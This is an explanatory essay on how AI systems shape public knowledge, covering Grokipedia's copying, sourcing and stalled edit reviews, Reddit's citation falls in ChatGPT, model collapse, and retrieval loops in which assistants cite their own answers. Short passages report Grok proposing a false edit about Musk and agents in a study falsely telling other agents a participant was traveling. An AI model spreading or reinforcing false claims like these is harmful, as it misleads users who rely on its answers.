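Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grokipedia on October 27, 2025, with 885,279 articles. Musk considers Wikipedia politically biased, but he used it as his starting point. His team told xAI's chatbot, Grok, to go through the million most popular Wikipedia articles and "add, modify and delete", according to *Musk’s AI-powered Grokipedia* (Tuquero, 2025).

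Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025), in *What did Elon change?*, downloaded almost all of Grokipedia within three days of its launch and compared it with Wikipedia. Grokipedia had only 12 percent as many articles as the English Wikipedia, but the matching Wikipedia articles had received 69 percent of the English Wikipedia's page views in October, so the selection evidently favored popular topics. Of Grokipedia's articles, 56 percent carried a notice that the content came from Wikipedia.

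The researchers also scored how close each article was in meaning to its Wikipedia counterpart, on a scale where 1 means identical. Articles with the notice averaged 0.90 and the others 0.77. *Wikipedia vs Grokipedia* (Law, 2026) describes a similar test by the search-data company Ahrefs in which even articles on unrelated subjects scored about 0.62, so 0.77 indicates less similarity than it seems to.

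Some passages in Grokipedia were identical to Wikipedia's, including the mistakes. Wikipedia's article on an Indian power station contained the phrase "Commissioned on 1996", and Grokipedia's article had the same typo but no notice crediting Wikipedia. Across Grokipedia, only about one citation in 100,000 pointed to Wikipedia or its sister projects. A reader who found the same claim in both encyclopedias could easily have thought that one independently confirmed the other.

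Grok used weaker sources where it wrote more freely. Wikipedia's editors keep a list that rates 880 much-discussed websites. Sites they consider generally unreliable supplied 5.4 percent of Grokipedia's citations, compared with 2.9 percent of Wikipedia's. Among articles without the notice, 11.7 percent cited at least one site that Wikipedia's editors have blacklisted, compared with 0.9 percent of the matching Wikipedia articles. Grokipedia is more likely to include a bad source because it cites about twice as many overall, but that can't account for a thirteenfold difference. The list does favor Wikipedia, whose editors are supposed to follow it. The gap was smaller under independent ratings, which classed 27 percent of Wikipedia's citations and 21 percent of Grokipedia's as going to sites of fairly high quality.

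On controversial topics, 85 percent of Grokipedia's articles cited a generally unreliable site, compared with 53 percent of Wikipedia's, according to figures that DiResta quotes in *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities*. Trinity College Dublin and Technological University Dublin compared nearly 18,000 pairs of articles and found that many of Grokipedia's closely resembled Wikipedia's, while a substantial minority differed markedly in style, sourcing and political leaning.

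Tuquero checked individual articles for PolitiFact. Grokipedia's article titled "Monday" was a 96 percent match for Wikipedia's but omitted all 22 of Wikipedia's references. Grok had added to the article on the singer Feist that her father died in May 2021, citing a magazine article from 2017. PolitiFact later withdrew one of the errors it had alleged, because Grokipedia had been right about the order of events at the Nobel ceremony.

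### Grok's suggestions to itself

People can't edit Grokipedia directly. They submit a suggestion through a form, and Grok accepts or rejects it. In the site's first months, the median decision took about three minutes. Grok also submits suggestions to itself. These rose steeply in December 2025 and came to make up more than three-quarters of all suggestions, according to CJR's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026), which used an analysis of the public edit log by the Tow Center, a journalism research group at Columbia University.

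Grok accepted about two-thirds of its own suggestions and 70 percent of those from people, so it showed no sign of favoring its own. But using the same model as writer and reviewer is a weakness. On January 31, 2026, Grok suggested adding to Musk's article that the files about the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein had never mentioned Musk, although a batch released the day before mentioned him several times. Thelwall found that different models tend to miss the same retracted papers, and a writer and reviewer that are the same model probably share even more blind spots.

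### How two researchers established that the edits had stopped

In the summer of 2026, Renée DiResta of Georgetown University noticed that some suggested edits to Grokipedia had been waiting for more than six weeks. She and Ronald Robertson of Stanford investigated several possible explanations in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone* (2026). They first considered whether Grok was avoiding sensitive subjects. To test this, they submitted a dull, easily checked fact, that Musk's rocket company SpaceX had first sold shares to the public on June 12. Other users had already suggested the same edit, some of them a day after the sale, and all the requests were still in review.

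Robertson and DiResta next looked at popular articles, where they expected any remaining activity to be. Grokipedia publishes no ranking of its pages, but its search box suggests the most viewed titles containing a typed word. They entered the 10,000 most common title words and collected more than 300,000 pages. In their sample, 34,519 pages had at least one suggested edit, for a total of 225,496 suggestions. The most recent decision on any of them was more than three months old. On the article about ChatGPT, Grok had approved twelve edits submitted on April 24 but had not decided on any submitted later. Decisions had also stalled on the article about a second-division football club.

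Across the sample, 13,002 suggestions were still in review. After April, people were submitting about 216 a week, which would account for only about 3,200 of them by early August. Many of the others had apparently stalled before the general halt.

Grok had been approving about three-quarters of the suggestions labeled as factual updates, which made up 97 percent of the total, so it seems unlikely that spam forced xAI to close the queue. Grok had also phased out its own suggestions between March and mid-April, before the reviews ended.

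The log alone could not prove that the articles had stopped changing, and it was unreliable. A mass rewrite on March 14 had altered the passages that many suggestions referred to, and the site then relabeled accepted edits as rejected, including several that were still in the articles. DiResta and Robertson therefore compared copies of about 480 pages from before and after April 24 in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. The text had not changed on any of them. If these pages were a random sample, it is unlikely that more than about one page in 160 had changed. The true proportion may be even lower, because archived pages tend to be the more popular ones, which would normally change more often.

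In August, Grok posted on X that Grokipedia had accepted no edits since April. DiResta told Kate Klonick about the post in the podcast *Grokipedia's Deafening Silence with Renée DiResta* (Klonick, DiResta and Patja, 2026), and suspected that Grok had picked up the claim from her own article. If so, the apparent confirmation was another copy of the original finding. The company did not respond to The Verge's request for comment, according to The Next Web's *Elon Musk's AI answer to Wikipedia has quietly stopped updating*.

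### What the halt did to Grokipedia's standing

Grokipedia was out of date about a death as well as the SpaceX share sale. *Invisible Source Skew* (Klonick and DiResta, 2026) points out that the site still listed the actor Vincent Pastore as alive. The SpaceX case comes close to the definition of lock-in. The fact was beyond dispute, the correction had a date, and users had submitted it to the system responsible for the article. But nothing had reinforced the old version, which remained because the process that would have replaced it had stopped running.

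People kept visiting Grokipedia during the halt. The traffic-measurement company Similarweb estimated 6.7 million visits in June, the second full month. It is less certain that AI assistants kept citing the site. The usual evidence is Law's count of about 356,200 citations across AI systems, mostly in ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode, but he published it on March 3, 2026, seven weeks before the halt, and doesn't say when the questions behind it were asked. Storyboard18 reports a still earlier count by Ahrefs, which found Grokipedia in more than 263,000 ChatGPT responses to 13.6 million prompts, or about 2 percent. DiResta says that other systems continued to treat the site as reputable. That is plausible, because a retriever can find a frozen page as easily as a maintained one, but only a count from after April could confirm it.

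Law's figures are better evidence that a new source can enter AI answers without first becoming popular.

| | Wikipedia's lead over Grokipedia, March 2026 |
|---|---|
| Estimated visits from search engines | 1,615 times as many |
| Links from other websites | 622 times as many |
| Citations in AI answers | 70 times as many |

Grokipedia, then only four months old, had 356,000 citations. It would have had about 40,000 if assistants cited the two sites in proportion to their links. Google's AI Overviews, which stay closer to ordinary search results, rarely cited it. An early lead in links therefore seems to protect established sources less in some AI services than in ordinary search, which helps newcomers equally whether or not they are accurate.

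ChatGPT seems to have used Grokipedia mainly on topics that few other sources covered. When the Guardian tested ChatGPT in January 2026, it cited Grokipedia on obscure topics but not on those where the site was known to be misleading, according to Gizmodo. An assistant that relied on an outdated article about SpaceX would probably also retrieve newer reports of the share sale. For a little-known person's biography, it might find no other source, and that person could not get an error fixed during the halt.

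Corrections resumed in late September 2026. IT之家's *马斯克的AI维基百科Grokipedia推出v0.3版本* (2026), a Chinese technology report dated October 1, says the site was accepting edits again and had a new logo and redesigned pages for the home screen and for following edits. In *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia is littered with mistakes* (2026), the journalist Bill Adair confirms that updates had resumed but calls the site "still a hot mess". In November he counted 32 errors in the article about himself. A second article combined his career with that of a baseball player of the same name who died in 2002. Wikipedia's much shorter article about him had no errors. It is unclear how many of the leftover spring suggestions Grok has since reviewed.

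Adair also found that Grokipedia had details and context that Wikipedia lacked. DiResta considered about two-thirds of her own Grokipedia entry excellent. An AI-written encyclopedia can be useful, but only if its errors continue to be corrected.

### Reddit's two falls

Reddit entered 2025 with many of the advantages that are supposed to keep a source dominant. It had an enormous archive, and OpenAI and Google had each agreed to pay for its data, reportedly about $60 million to $70 million. But its share of ChatGPT's citations fell from roughly 10 percent to 2 percent that September. Promptwatch, a company that tracks citations in AI answers, reported another fall in August 2026.

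Semrush's *The Most-Cited Domains in AI* (2025) also covers the first fall, based on more than 230,000 prompts repeated every week for thirteen weeks. It gives the share of ChatGPT's answers that cited Reddit at least once, rather than Reddit's share of all citations.

| Period | What the firm measured | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Share of ChatGPT's citations | About 10 percent | About 2 percent |
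| August to mid-September 2025 | Share of ChatGPT's answers citing Reddit | About 60 percent | About 10 percent |
| August 2026 | Share of ChatGPT's citations | 3.83 percent | 0.52 percent |

After the first fall, Reddit and Wikipedia were still the two sites ChatGPT cited most. Reddit may then have partly recovered. Hello Partner, a marketing news site, reports that earlier in 2026 Semrush ranked Reddit the most-cited site across several AI services. The 2 percent and the later 3.83 percent may come from different sets of prompts, so the difference between them doesn't measure the recovery.

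Promptwatch, Semrush and Ahrefs sell tools to companies that want to appear in AI answers, so they have a reason to publicize dramatic changes. Their prompts may also differ from what ordinary users ask. The programmer Simon Willison treats Promptwatch's reports as marketing that still contains credible hints (Willison, 2026). No independent count exists to confirm the exact size of either fall.

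### Explanations for the falls

Many analysts blamed the 2025 fall on Google, which around September 11 stopped letting automated tools request 100 search results at once. This limited many tools to the first page or two. If ChatGPT used search results bought from such a tool, it would have lost the lower-ranked pages, where Reddit threads often appear.

Semrush doubts that this was the whole cause. Only 34 percent of Reddit's Google rankings were between 21st and 100th place, so losing all of them would cut its citations by about a third if every ranking mattered equally. That estimate leaves out pages in 11th to 20th place, which tools limited to the first ten results would also have lost, but the actual fall was still much larger. Sergei Rogulin of Semrush thinks OpenAI was trying to make ChatGPT less dependent on a few sites and harder to manipulate. Wikipedia's fall at the same time,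 from about 55 percent of answers to less than 20, fits that idea but doesn't rule out the Google explanation, since both sites could have lost lower-ranked pages.

In 2026 the leading explanation for the drop in Reddit's share of ChatGPT citations was a change in how ChatGPT searches. Before answering, ChatGPT may send several background queries to a search engine. On August 8 the proportion of those queries restricted to a single website jumped from 0.37 to 16.8 percent, and the average number of queries per answer rose from 1.08 to 1.83. Reddit's share fell that day from just under 4 percent to about 2.5. Search Engine Journal's *Why Reddit’s ChatGPT Citation Drop Isn’t Fully Explained* points out that it did not fall below 1 percent until August 14.

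Dilution might explain the first step. If the additional queries produced citations at the usual rate but none from Reddit, Reddit's share would fall from 3.83 to about 2.3 percent even if it lost no existing citations. Dilution can't plausibly explain the second step, because the total number of citations would have to grow more than sevenfold for Reddit's share to reach 0.52 percent without Reddit losing any.

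Axios' *Reddit fades from ChatGPT citations* (2026) reports that Reddit's citations also fell by 11 percent in Google's AI Overviews and 31 percent in AI Mode. A change inside ChatGPT would not affect Google's services, so part of the decline may have had another cause. Promptwatch has not ruled out a fault in its data collection and calls the size of the fall provisional. Willison looked for an instruction telling ChatGPT to avoid Reddit and found none. OpenAI has not confirmed any explanation for either fall and did not answer Gizmodo's request for comment on the second.

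None of these figures measures whether ChatGPT's answers became more or less accurate. If Rogulin is right, OpenAI was partly trying to improve accuracy, since marketers had learned to plant recommendations on Reddit. But a cut across the whole site removes firsthand reports and useful corrections along with the planted posts. If the cause was Google's limit on search results, the change had nothing to do with the quality of Reddit's posts.

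### Changes that users cannot see

Klonick and DiResta call this kind of influence "invisible source skew". They mean that AI companies gradually shape what people learn through routine product decisions about which sources to retrieve, which to maintain and which data to buy. Their example of retrieval is Reddit, and their example of maintenance is Grokipedia. For data purchases, they describe Google's $10 million bid for the internal records of Spirit Airlines, which include about 100 million emails. Companies still in business rarely sell such records, so a model that used them to learn about business would learn mostly from companies that failed.

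Each decision can be reasonable by itself, and Klonick and DiResta find no sign of bad intent. They worry that people outside the companies can't see or challenge the decisions. Their description fits the cases well except for the word "gradual", since one source lost most of its citations within days.

The sudden changes matter most for path dependence. A large lead is hard to overturn in the urn model, but a company that operates an assistant can change the rule for drawing. Such a change is the sort of outside shock that David says a locked-in system needs. It can end the advantage of a source that arrived early, but also that of a source that deserved its lead. Reddit told Axios that the fall had "no meaningful impact" on its business, because AI services send it little traffic, but ChatGPT users had no similar assurance about their answers.

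### Newer pages and older errors

A preference for recent pages can also weaken an early lead. After experimenting with ChatGPT, Willison believes its search tool accepts a setting for how recent the results should be. Such a setting would be useful for news and prices. It could also bring in recent work that a model working from memory might miss. GPT-4o, for example, tended to leave out the newest papers when Algaba and colleagues asked it for references.

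The effect on errors depends on what people publish next. In an extreme case, each writer copies the newest page on a subject. If writers again repair one mistake in ten and garble one correct claim in a hundred, the long-run share of mistaken pages is the same as in the urn. But because writers ignore older pages, the starting point loses influence much faster. Six new pages halve its influence, whereas in the urn the number of pages had to grow 550-fold.

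This also means that a correction can be displaced quickly, since a careful article may be the newest page only until someone publishes a careless one. The mistake then passes through ten new pages, on average, before a writer corrects it, even if older pages have the right answer.

A page's age can be misleading, as Grokipedia shows. In Law's comparison, Grokipedia's pages were on average 67 days old, counting from when Ahrefs first detected them, while Wikipedia's were 3,381 days old. A ranker that halved a page's weight for every year of age would give the average Grokipedia page about 540 times the weight of the average Wikipedia page. If it halved the weight every ten years instead, the Grokipedia page would have less than twice the weight. Neither figure comes from a real assistant, and Wikipedia's editors constantly revise many old pages, so a ranker that used the date of the last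 revision would give Wikipedia much more weight.

Using revision dates would also penalize a frozen encyclopedia, though slowly. If a page's weight halved every year, five months without changes would reduce it by only a quarter. Anyone who copied an outdated Grokipedia article onto a new page during those months would have reset its age to zero. To avoid rewarding such copies, a ranker would need the date when someone last checked the claim against evidence, which the page's own date doesn't show. For example, Grokipedia's article on the Indian power station was new in October 2025, but its typo came from an older page.

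## What happens when an AI assistant retrieves articles written from its own answers

If someone publishes an AI assistant's answer as an article, the assistant may later retrieve that article and treat it as a new source. Researchers first studied this kind of loop in training, where models learned from the output of earlier models. More recent simulations study it in retrieval. In one, runs that started with the same question and the same pages ended with different answers.

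### Models trained on their own output

*RAG Collapse* (Druck and Smith, 2026) illustrates the training problem with a fair die. Suppose someone rolls it ten times, never gets a 2, and reweights the die to match those rolls. A 2 can then never come up again. Ten rolls of a fair die miss at least one number 73 percent of the time. Because lost numbers can't return, repeated rolling and reweighting eventually leaves only one number, usually within about twenty rounds.

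*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "model collapse" for the equivalent process in AI models. It shows that, if sampling is the only source of error, an outcome's chance of being the last one left equals its original probability, so each number on the die has one chance in six. If 70 percent of the original texts give the right date for an event and 30 percent give a wrong one, the wrong date has a 30 percent chance of becoming the only one. Rare items tend to disappear first because a limited sample often misses them.

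To test this on language, Shumailov and colleagues trained a small model on Wikipedia text, then trained each later version on text generated by the previous one. The later versions became worse at predicting real Wikipedia text. The decline was minor when they included a random 10 percent of the original text in each round.

Developers usually add new training text to the old instead of replacing it. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compared the two approaches using small language models and simple children's stories. Errors increased from one model to the next when each model's stories replaced the previous collection, but stayed level or fell when the new stories were added to it. The larger collection does not fully explain the difference, because models still got worse when an equally large set of generated stories replaced the originals.

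The die shows why keeping old data helps. If each new batch of ten rolls joins all the earlier ones, the process becomes a Pólya urn, in which the shares settle down. Each batch is a smaller part of the total than the last, so the squared error it adds shrinks roughly as 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, and the total never exceeds about 1.64 times the squared error of the first batch. Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved that the error also stays bounded in a sequence of simple linear models. Keeping the original data limits further drift, but it also preserves any mistakes in that data. If the first ten rolls included no 2, for example, later batches won't include one either.

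Researchers still disagree about how well this protects models. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites a proof that collapse can persist in mixtures of real and generated data, and suggests that each round may need fresh real data. The dispute is partly about what "model collapse" means, since *Position* (2025) counts eight definitions, some of them incompatible. In the networks analyzed in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026), a model can learn entirely from another model's output without collapsing, as long as that other model has stable sources.

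### Three ways to return a model's answers to it

Retrieval could narrow answers faster than training does, because each answer depends on a few pages instead of a huge collection. Druck and Smith tested this with self-authored references, retrieved documents that the same model wrote from its earlier answers.

The study used 1,019 questions that have no single correct answer. Most called for a comparison of named things, such as the best restaurants in San Francisco. The rest were more general, such as how to improve one's personal branding. The starting pages were ones that ChatGPT or Google's AI Overviews had cited for the same questions in January 2026.

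In each round, a model answered the question ten times from the pages it had, then expanded one or more of its answers into articles. Its instructions were not to change the answer. Druck and Smith returned these articles to the model in three ways:

- **Replace All** exchanged every page for a self-authored one in each of 10 rounds.
- **Replace One** exchanged one original page per round and ran for 20 rounds.
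- **Search** added one article per round to a pool that still held the original pages, then gave the model the ten passages that best matched the question. It ran for 30 rounds.

A comparison question counted as collapsed when all ten answers named exactly the same items, and a general question did when GPT-5.2 judged every sampled pair of answers to be paraphrases. In a control without self-authored articles, answers varied only as much as expected from repeated sampling.

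Of the 1,528 runs, 79.6 percent ended in collapse. The table shows the percentage of questions that met the definition in the first round, before the model had seen any of its own articles, and in the last round.

| Model and design | Comparison questions, first round | Comparison questions, last round | General questions, first round | General questions, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Chat, Replace All | 3 | 88 | 30 | 91 |
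| GPT-5.2 Chat, Replace One | 3 | 88 | 21 | 95 |
| GPT-5.2 Chat, Search | 2 | 77 | 32 | 75 |
| GPT-5.2, Search | 7 | 74 | 8 | 83 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, Replace One | 3 | 80 | 7 | 69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Replace One | 2 | 92 | 11 | 98 |

The comparison questions give the clearest result, because hardly any had collapsed at the start. About two-thirds of all runs used search, which is the most realistic design because the model's articles have to compete with the original pages.

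A single self-authored page could be enough to make a question collapse. With GPT-5.2 Chat, 23 percent of comparison questions had collapsed after one such page entered the Replace One design, compared with 29 percent at the same point in Replace All, where every page was by then self-authored.

### Nine runs of the same question

One of the questions, about the live-video site Twitch, was "Who are the best Twitch streamers currently?" Druck and Smith gave GPT-5.2 the same pages ten times and got ten different answers. All ten named Kai Cenat, five named xQc and two named Squeezie. They then ran the Replace One design. By the fifth round, all ten answers named the same set of streamers, which included xQc but not Ninja, whom many of the first answers had named.

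Druck and Smith ran this question nine times from the same starting pages, and different streamers survived each time. This directly measures path dependence, as the parallel worlds of Music Lab did. It covers only one question, because they ran most questions once to save money. At about $5 a run, running 100 questions nine times each would cost about $4,500 and would show how common such differences are.

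Across the comparison questions, about 7 to 10 percent of the items that appeared in every first-round answer later dropped out. For example, the game *Half-Life* was in all ten first-round answers to a question about the best video games of all time, but in none by round 10. Some of these items may have been less consistent choices than the first round suggested, since an item that a model names 90 percent of the time has about a 35 percent chance of appearing in all ten answers.

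The models' answers also made the sources appear to agree more than they did. Items generally appeared in a larger share of the answers than of the pages, and their share of the answers was already close to its maximum when they were on about five of ten pages. An item with a moderate lead can therefore come to appear in nearly all the answers in one step, much as it would with a reinforcement exponent above 1.

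### Why a model's own articles have so much influence

In the second round of Replace One, each set of pages contained one self-authored page. These pages had a citation rate of 38.9 percent, compared with 9.4 percent for other AI-written pages and 7.4 percent for human-written ones, so being AI-written made little difference by itself. About 40 percent of the original pages were already AI-written, but only about 3 percent of the comparison questions had collapsed at the start.

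Differences in measured quality did not fully explain why self-authored pages were cited more often. GPT-5.2 scored all the pages on eight qualities and rated the self-authored ones higher on most, especially on how directly they answered the question, but the same on accuracy. When Druck and Smith compared only pages with top scores for directness, organization and relevance, self-authored pages had a citation rate of 38.2 percent, compared with 13.3 percent for originals. In a statistical model that adjusted for all eight scores, self-authorship added 26 percentage points to the citation rate and AI authorship added nothing.

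Druck and Smith suggest that the models favor their own writing, as language models did when judging texts in an earlier study, but they can't tell whether the cause is the style or the content. Each self-authored article also condenses the pages it competes with, so a model may favor it simply because it can support more of the next answer than any one of those pages. The quality scores may capture only part of this advantage. Testing whether a model also favors articles that another model wrote from the same pages would help separate the explanations.

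The experiment by Yu and colleagues offers a rough comparison, because the same small model wrote the added pages and composed the answers. When the model's pages held 43 percent of the top-ten places under BM25, they received 56 percent of the citations, so the model cited each of them about 1.7 times as often as an original page in the top ten. The ratio was as low as 1.1 with more added pages or the other ranker. The added pages blended several originals and did not repeat the model's answer. The smaller advantage suggests that style matters less than matching the model's own answer, although the questions and models also differed.

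### From the simulation to real assistants

Druck and Smith do not show that collapse is happening in deployed assistants. Their simulations' biggest simplification is that nobody else publishes anything. In the Search design, the pool starts with ten pages, and by the end about three-quarters of its pages come from the assistant's own answers. On the real web, new reviews and firsthand reports would keep arriving, and they could restore variety much as exploration does in a recommender.

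That supply could shrink because AI answers divert visits that pay for new content, as the theoretical paper *AI and the Collapse of the www* points out. In its model, an AI platform that sends too few readers to other sites can make it unsustainable to produce costly information, even if every answer is accurate. The paper doesn't measure how close the web is to that point.

Graphite, which employs Druck and Smith, advises companies on becoming more visible in AI search, so it benefits when companies worry about what assistants cite. It has published the raw data, so other researchers can check it. An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that the company was "constantly refining" its search indexing and ranking (*AI's brain is getting bloated with AI content*, 2026).

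Assistants cite many AI-written pages. GPTZero, a detection program, classified 38.9 percent of ChatGPT's sources for these questions as AI-written or mixed in January 2026 and 42.7 percent in June. (The January figure matches the 38.9 percent citation rate by coincidence.) Both figures are much higher than Allaham and Diakopoulos's 16 percent, partly because most of the questions are requests to compare products, businesses and other named things. For the general questions, the proportion was 21 percent in January and 28 percent in June. An earlier study, Graphite's *How Does AI-Generated Content Perform in Search and Answer Engines?*, found that people wrote 82 percent of the articles AI assistants cited.

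Nobody knows how many of these pages began as an answer from the assistant that now cites them. The loop also occurs only when the assistant searches. Graphite's *Do Not Force Search in Prompt Tracking* cites Similarweb's estimate that only 7 percent of ChatGPT responses in the United States include citations. ChatGPT searched when answering 58 percent of comparison questions in August 2026, so any collapse is most likely to appear in recommendations.

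### Several models that share a pool

Answers can converge even if no model favors its own writing. In *LLM Web Dynamics*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2025) gave three small models from American, Chinese and French companies a shared pool of 20 posts about cryptocurrency, split almost evenly between positive, neutral and negative. In each round, every model read a random half of the pool, wrote 40 one-sentence answers about Bitcoin's prospects, and added one of them to the pool.

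After 60 rounds, AI had written 90 percent of the pool, and a measure of the difference between the models' answers had fallen from about 20 to 5. At first, one model predicted a stable price of around $30,000. By the end, all three predicted mainstream adoption alongside "market volatility and security concerns". The models read posts at random, so this convergence didn't require a ranker or self-preference.

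Wang and colleagues describe the convergence as neither good nor bad in itself. The final sentence is vague but not false, and it may be a fair summary of the original posts. The experiment used one question and older models, so it is better evidence that convergence can happen than of how often it happens.

### Questions with a correct answer

Druck and Smith excluded factual questions because the answers should agree. Agreement on a correct date is harmless, but the loop could also make wrong answers permanent. In *Spiral of Silence*, Chen, He and colleagues (2024) tested whether it does, using 200 questions from each of four standard factual question sets. In each of ten rounds, five language models wrote a short background document for every question, and the researchers added these to the search index. From the second round on, the models read the top five search results before writing.

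The proportion of correct answers barely changed, but the search results became much more polarized. At first, the top five results for a wrongly answered question often included a page with the right answer. By the tenth round, they almost never did, while nearly all the results for correctly answered questions were right. In the later rounds, fewer than 1 percent of answers switched between right and wrong.

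This is lock-in of error for questions whose correct pages remained in the index, because the better evidence was still available but AI-written pages had pushed it down the rankings. Human-written text fell below 10 percent of the top fifty results. Chen and colleagues did not rerun the process from the same starting point, so it isn't known whether chance decided which errors became fixed.

In a version of the experiment that introduced stronger models over time, accuracy on one set of questions rose from 30 to 34 percent, even though the share of questions with a correct page among the top twenty search results fell from 69 to 48 percent. The models evidently relied more on what they had learned in training. Current assistants have learned far more than these models had, which should protect them on familiar facts but less on obscure or recent ones.

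The search method also mattered. When Chen and colleagues first added five AI-written documents per question, these took more than 80 percent of the top-five places under one dense retriever. Under BM25, which matches words, they took 20 to 58 percent. Part of this advantage may have reflected real relevance, since the models had written each document to answer the exact question. But *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) finds that a preference can also come from the examples used to train a retriever. If surface features of the text happen to correlate with relevance in those examples, the retriever can learn to favor text with those features, including AI-written pages.

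Chen and colleagues also started the process with documents that supported a chosen false answer to each question. On two of the four sets, the models then gave the false answer more often than the correct one. Correct answers recovered slightly over ten rounds, but the false ones persisted.

The false pages in Yu and colleagues' experiment did much less damage, perhaps because the models were newer. The model that wrote those pages also altered each one separately, so they would not necessarily agree with one another. All of the documents that Chen and colleagues planted for a question supported the same false answer, as copies of one mistaken article would.

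### The same claim on several pages

Repetition can outweigh a source's standing. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) showed 13 freely downloadable models two tables with conflicting information about an invented person, place or product. Because the facts were fictional, the models could not have learned them in training. Most models preferred tables attributed to a government body or a newspaper over those attributed to a private person or a social media account.

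When the social media table appeared twice, every model now favored it over the government's table, even when both copies came from the same account. The repetition shifted the models' preference by 30 percentage points on average. Identical tables from two different accounts shifted it by 34 points. But when a single table named both accounts as its source, the shift was only 6 points, and the models still favored the government's table. The models were responding mainly to the repeated text and much less to the number of sources.

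These were forced choices between two equally plausible facts, and the models could not reason in writing before answering. Real assistants have more to base an answer on. Repetition also seems to matter less when there are only a few pages and the model already favors an answer. In *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026), one or two documents could change a model's answer only if they offered distinct evidence. With more documents, paraphrased copies were no less effective than distinct evidence.

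Two studies from November 2026 examined what happens after a model has accepted a false claim. In one, *Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems*, some AI agents in a scheduling task falsely told others that a participant would be traveling all week. The researchers took 220 cases in which an agent had believed the claim and asked the question again with different messages removed.

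| Messages removed | False answers |
|---|---|
| None | 58 percent |
| The single most important one | 50 percent |
| The whole set that supported the claim | 2 percent |

Removing the whole set raised correct answers from 18 to 80 percent. A website that corrects its page may therefore have little effect on an assistant while other copies remain.

*Knowledge After Collapse* (2026) covers 115 cases in which a model had adopted a false claim. When the researchers followed up with another false claim, presented as a correction, along with verified evidence against it, only 24 of the answers were correct. When they reworded the original request instead, 101 were correct. The models could still produce the right answer, so the false claim had not replaced what they learned in training. It is less clear how an ordinary user would know to ask again.

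### Possible remedies

The most obvious remedy is to remove AI-written pages from the search results. Chen and colleagues tried this with a program that detects AI-written text. Human-written pages still made up more than 30 percent of the top five results after ten rounds, but accuracy fell on all four sets of questions, in one case by more than 14 percent. The program had probably removed useful human-written pages by mistake. Filtering out results that closely resembled each other preserved accuracy but kept fewer human-written pages. Both filters slowed the process but did not stop it.

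A filter would also have to catch nearly every page the model wrote. If a detector catches 90 percent of them and the index contains ten, the chance that at least one gets through is 65 percent. A detector also could not catch an article that a person wrote after asking ChatGPT for a list of the best films, because the text would be human even though the model chose the films.

Using several models might slow the loss of variety, and *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) presents this as a remedy in training. It is unlikely to be enough by itself in retrieval, since Chen and colleagues used five models and Wang and colleagues used three.

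Schuster and colleagues first tried to reduce the effect of repetition by telling models to ignore it, which helped, but usually not enough. They then trained a small model to give the same answer whether or not a table appeared twice, and told it to consider the credibility of its sources. Together these steps cut the effect by up to 79 percent and largely preserved the model's preferences among sources. Nobody has yet tested the method on ordinary web pages.

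Their experiment with the merged table suggests another approach. A search system could combine pages that make the same claim and show the model the claim once, with a list of its sources, so that copies would add little weight. But ten pages may agree because they share an origin or because ten people checked the claim. Yu and colleagues propose recording where pages get their information before they enter the index, which would help a system distinguish these cases. The record would have to include the assistant's own answers, and writers rarely disclose that an article came from one.

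## What happens when a model and its users learn from each other

People who believe an assistant's answer may repeat it to others and later to the assistant itself. Unlike publishing the answer as their own, this leaves no page that others can check. Developers train new versions on people's conversations and ratings, so a belief that came from a model can return to it looking like independent human opinion. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) propose that this loop will eventually lead a population to settle on false beliefs that contrary evidence can hardly change. Their proof identifies a mechanism that could entrench early mistakes, but their evidence from real conversations is much weaker.

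### An echo that looks like evidence

Suppose Maya measures a tower at 50 meters and tells the result to an assistant that has no other information about it. When she later asks for the height, the assistant answers 50 meters. She takes this as a second measurement that agrees with hers and becomes more confident, although only one measurement exists. If she then tells the assistant how sure she is, its next answer will sound more confident too, and her confidence can rise again.

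Qiu and colleagues model this with one language model and *N* − 1 people, all estimating the same number. In every round, each of these agents makes a new measurement with some random error. Each agent keeps two estimates. The private estimate is the average of the agent's own measurements. The aggregate estimate combines the private estimate with what the agent has heard from others, and is the only one that others see.

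Every estimate has a weight that represents the amount of evidence behind it. (Statisticians call this precision, which is one divided by the variance.) If a single measurement counts as 1, a private estimate from *t* measurements has weight *t*. To update an aggregate estimate, an agent averages its private estimate with the others' latest aggregate estimates in proportion to their weights, after multiplying each of the others' weights by a number called trust. The new weight is

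*q*ᵢ(*t* + 1) = *p*ᵢ(*t* + 1) + Σⱼ *w*ᵢⱼ *q*ⱼ(*t*),

where *p* is the weight of the private estimate, *q* is the weight of the aggregate estimate, and *w*ᵢⱼ is agent *i*'s trust in agent *j*. At a trust of 1, the agent accepts the other's evidence at face value. At 0.1, it counts that evidence as a tenth of what the other reports.

These trust values form the trust matrix, a table with one row for each listener. The model's trust in each person is λ₁, and each person's trust in the model is λ₂. People don't hear from one another, so all the remaining entries are zero.

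The model's estimate already includes each person's earlier measurements, but people combine it with their own evidence as if the two were independent. They count their own evidence again each time the model repeats it, then pass the inflated total back to the model.

### When echoes outweigh measurements

Suppose one person reports an estimate with a weight of 1. This adds λ₁ to the weight of the model's estimate. When the model answers, each of the *N* − 1 people receives λ₁λ₂ of that weight, so a total of (*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂ comes back.

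If that total is below 1, each echo is weaker than the last, and everyone's estimate converges on the truth. If it is above 1, the echoes grow exponentially while the weight of a private estimate grows by only 1 per round, so new measurements soon make almost no difference. Qiu and colleagues prove that the probability of reaching the exact truth is then zero. In all 15 of their numerical runs with a total of 1.1, the group settled on a wrong value.

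With 101 agents and both trust levels at 0.1, the total is 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1, which is the threshold for lock-in. At the threshold, estimates still converge on the truth, though people become overconfident. If both levels rise to 0.11, the total is 1.21 and the group locks in, even though people discount the model's evidence by 89 percent.

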